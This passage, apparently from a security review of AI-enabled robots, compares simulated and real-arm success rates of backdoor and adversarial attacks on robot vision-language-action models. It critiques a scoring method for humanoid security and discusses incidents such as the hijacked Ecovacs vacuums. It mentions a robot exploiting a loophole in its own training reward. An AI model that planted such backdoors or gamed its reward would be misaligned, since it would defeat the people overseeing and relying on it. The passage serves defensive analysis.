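Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 attacks and 61 defences published up to 15 August 2026. They rated 50 of the attacks (86%) and 36 of the defences (59%) as directly concerning robots that use large general-purpose models. Many of the other defences come from neighbouring fields such as self-driving cars, so builders can't assume they will work as well on a household robot arm.

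Most of the attacks concern perception or the step that turns a model's output into movement. Robot memory, internal networks and attacks between robots have received little attention. Darknavy's jump from one robot to another is an example of the last. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that the number of papers reflects researchers' interests rather than what attackers are likely to do.

Their survey also records whether anyone tested each attack physically, but it leaves out the trials of DropVLA and AttackVLA on real robot arms. This makes it a poor basis for comparing the number of simulated and real tests. It is more informative to look at attacks that researchers tried in both settings.

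| Attack | Measure | Simulator | Laboratory arm | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropVLA | gripper opens | 98.7% | 20% | model, trigger and tasks |
| BackdoorVLA | full sequence completed | 48.2% | 50% | trigger object and tasks |
| Largest-error patch | attack success rate | 100% | just over 43% | robot and tasks |
| INFUSE | extra failures per 100 trials | about 92 | about 23 | model and tasks |

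Three of the four attacks did much worse on a real arm than in simulation, by a factor of two to five, but BackdoorVLA did not. Some of the drop in the other three may come from changes in the model, trigger, robot or tasks. The arms also often failed at their normal tasks, which left less for an attacker to disrupt. Four attacks are too few to show whether simulators generally exaggerate the danger.

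Attacks on ordinary software take fewer trials to confirm than attacks on learned models. A missing password check affects every robot with that firmware, whereas a learned model may respond differently each time the light changes, so researchers need hundreds of trials to estimate a success rate. Laflamme reproduced his attacks on four G1 robots, which is stronger evidence about that product than four successful trials with an adversarial patch would have been. The best evidence in the field therefore concerns platforms and cloud services. The evidence for attacks on VLA models is weaker, even where the reported success rates are higher.

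There is very little evidence on complete attack chains. Surve and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found only a few that examined attacks spanning more than one part of a robot.

### Security scores for three humanoids

Surve and colleagues also tried to measure the security of whole robots. They listed 39 attacks and 35 defences from the research literature and used them to score three humanoids. Agility Robotics' Digit got 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%.

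The score is a weighted average of how well a robot's defences cover each attack:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \iota_i\, \kappa_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i \iota_i}, \qquad \kappa_i = 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - \gamma_{ij}\,\mu_j\big)$$

Each attack's weight is its likelihood, *λ*, multiplied by its impact, *ι*. The coverage, *κ*, combines all the defences, based on how well each defence generally works against that attack (*γ*) and how fully the robot's maker has implemented it (*μ*). All four inputs run from 0 to 1, and attacks that don't apply to a robot are left out of the calculation.

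The likelihoods come from threat reports, expert judgement and records of known flaws, and those records partly reflect which products researchers have examined. The impact scale assigns 0.6 to a prolonged outage and 0.8 to a risk to people. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an outage with a likelihood of 0.8 a weight of 0.48, while an attack that has a likelihood of 0.5 and endangers people gets only 0.40. A hospital might reasonably want a different scale.

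The implementation ratings have the weakest support because Surve and colleagues based them on datasheets, official documents and an assumed typical use, and did not attack the robots. A maker that describes its protections in detail can earn a good rating even if they don't work. This method can also miss flaws such as the G1's shared keys, which researchers found only by examining the robot.

The formula for *κ* also assumes that defences fail independently, so weak defences add up quickly. A defence with only limited effect (0.25) and major gaps in its implementation (0.25) covers about 6% of an attack. Ten such defences together cover 48%, almost the same as the G1's overall score, and 35 would cover 90%. But if all ten run on one computer, an attacker with root access can remove them together.

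To test how much the scores depend on their judgements, Surve and colleagues varied the inputs at random by up to 25% and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The resulting margins were only 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points, but the test does not cover larger or consistent errors. The ratings for defences move in steps of 0.25, so correcting a 0.5 to a 0.75 is a change of 50%, twice the maximum tested. Random errors in hundreds of inputs also tend to cancel out, while a consistent error, such as assuming every datasheet is accurate, would not.

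Digit's lead over Pepper is too large for the random variation to explain, but it could come from better documentation or from different abilities. Surve and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank robots that do different things, since a simpler robot can score higher because it lacks vulnerable parts. The ratings for individual parts are more useful, because an engineer can look up why a part scored badly and check whether the reason is true. One of the 39 attacks, in which a robot finds a loophole in its own training reward, doesn't need an attacker.

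### Demonstrations and malicious incidents

Almost everything described so far was the work of researchers. OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, but it concerns the announcement of the UniPwn flaw, and nobody had attacked a customer's robot. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate how many have occurred.

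The vulnerability record for part of UniPwn (GCVE, 2025) lists its exploitation status as proof of concept as of October 2025. It also lists the attack as not automatable, although IEEE RAS reported that the discoverers had warned of a worm. The two sources may define automation differently, since an attacker would first have to get within Bluetooth range of a robot.

However, malicious attacks on robots have happened. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October. They shouted racist abuse through one vacuum's speaker and chased a dog with another. Ecovacs blamed passwords that the attackers had obtained elsewhere. Nobody was hurt, but this was a real incident because the robots were products in people's homes.

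Other malicious cases are related to this subject but do not clearly involve AI-enabled robots. The criminals behind the LiteLLM attacks hit software that robot builders may use, but no affected robot is known. Armed forces on both sides of the war in Ukraine jam and spoof the satellite signals of drones, many of which have no learned model. The attackers in all these cases needed only stolen passwords, a trusted package or a strong radio signal, and did not have to deceive a neural network.

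This may change as more robots rely on learned models, and some attacks may already have gone unrecognised. Zikai Xu of Darknavy told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured a person's foot, and that a four-legged robot had run into children at a conference in Beijing in August 2025. Neither he nor Qiao attributed these incidents to attackers, and a fault is the more likely explanation. But in the system that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled, no component keeps a log that an attacker couldn't alter, so an investigator couldn't tell a bad order from a bad plan, a false sensor reading or a forged message. A lack of known attacks would be good evidence that there had been none only if robots kept signed records of their orders, plans, sensor readings and messages where the main computer couldn't rewrite them.
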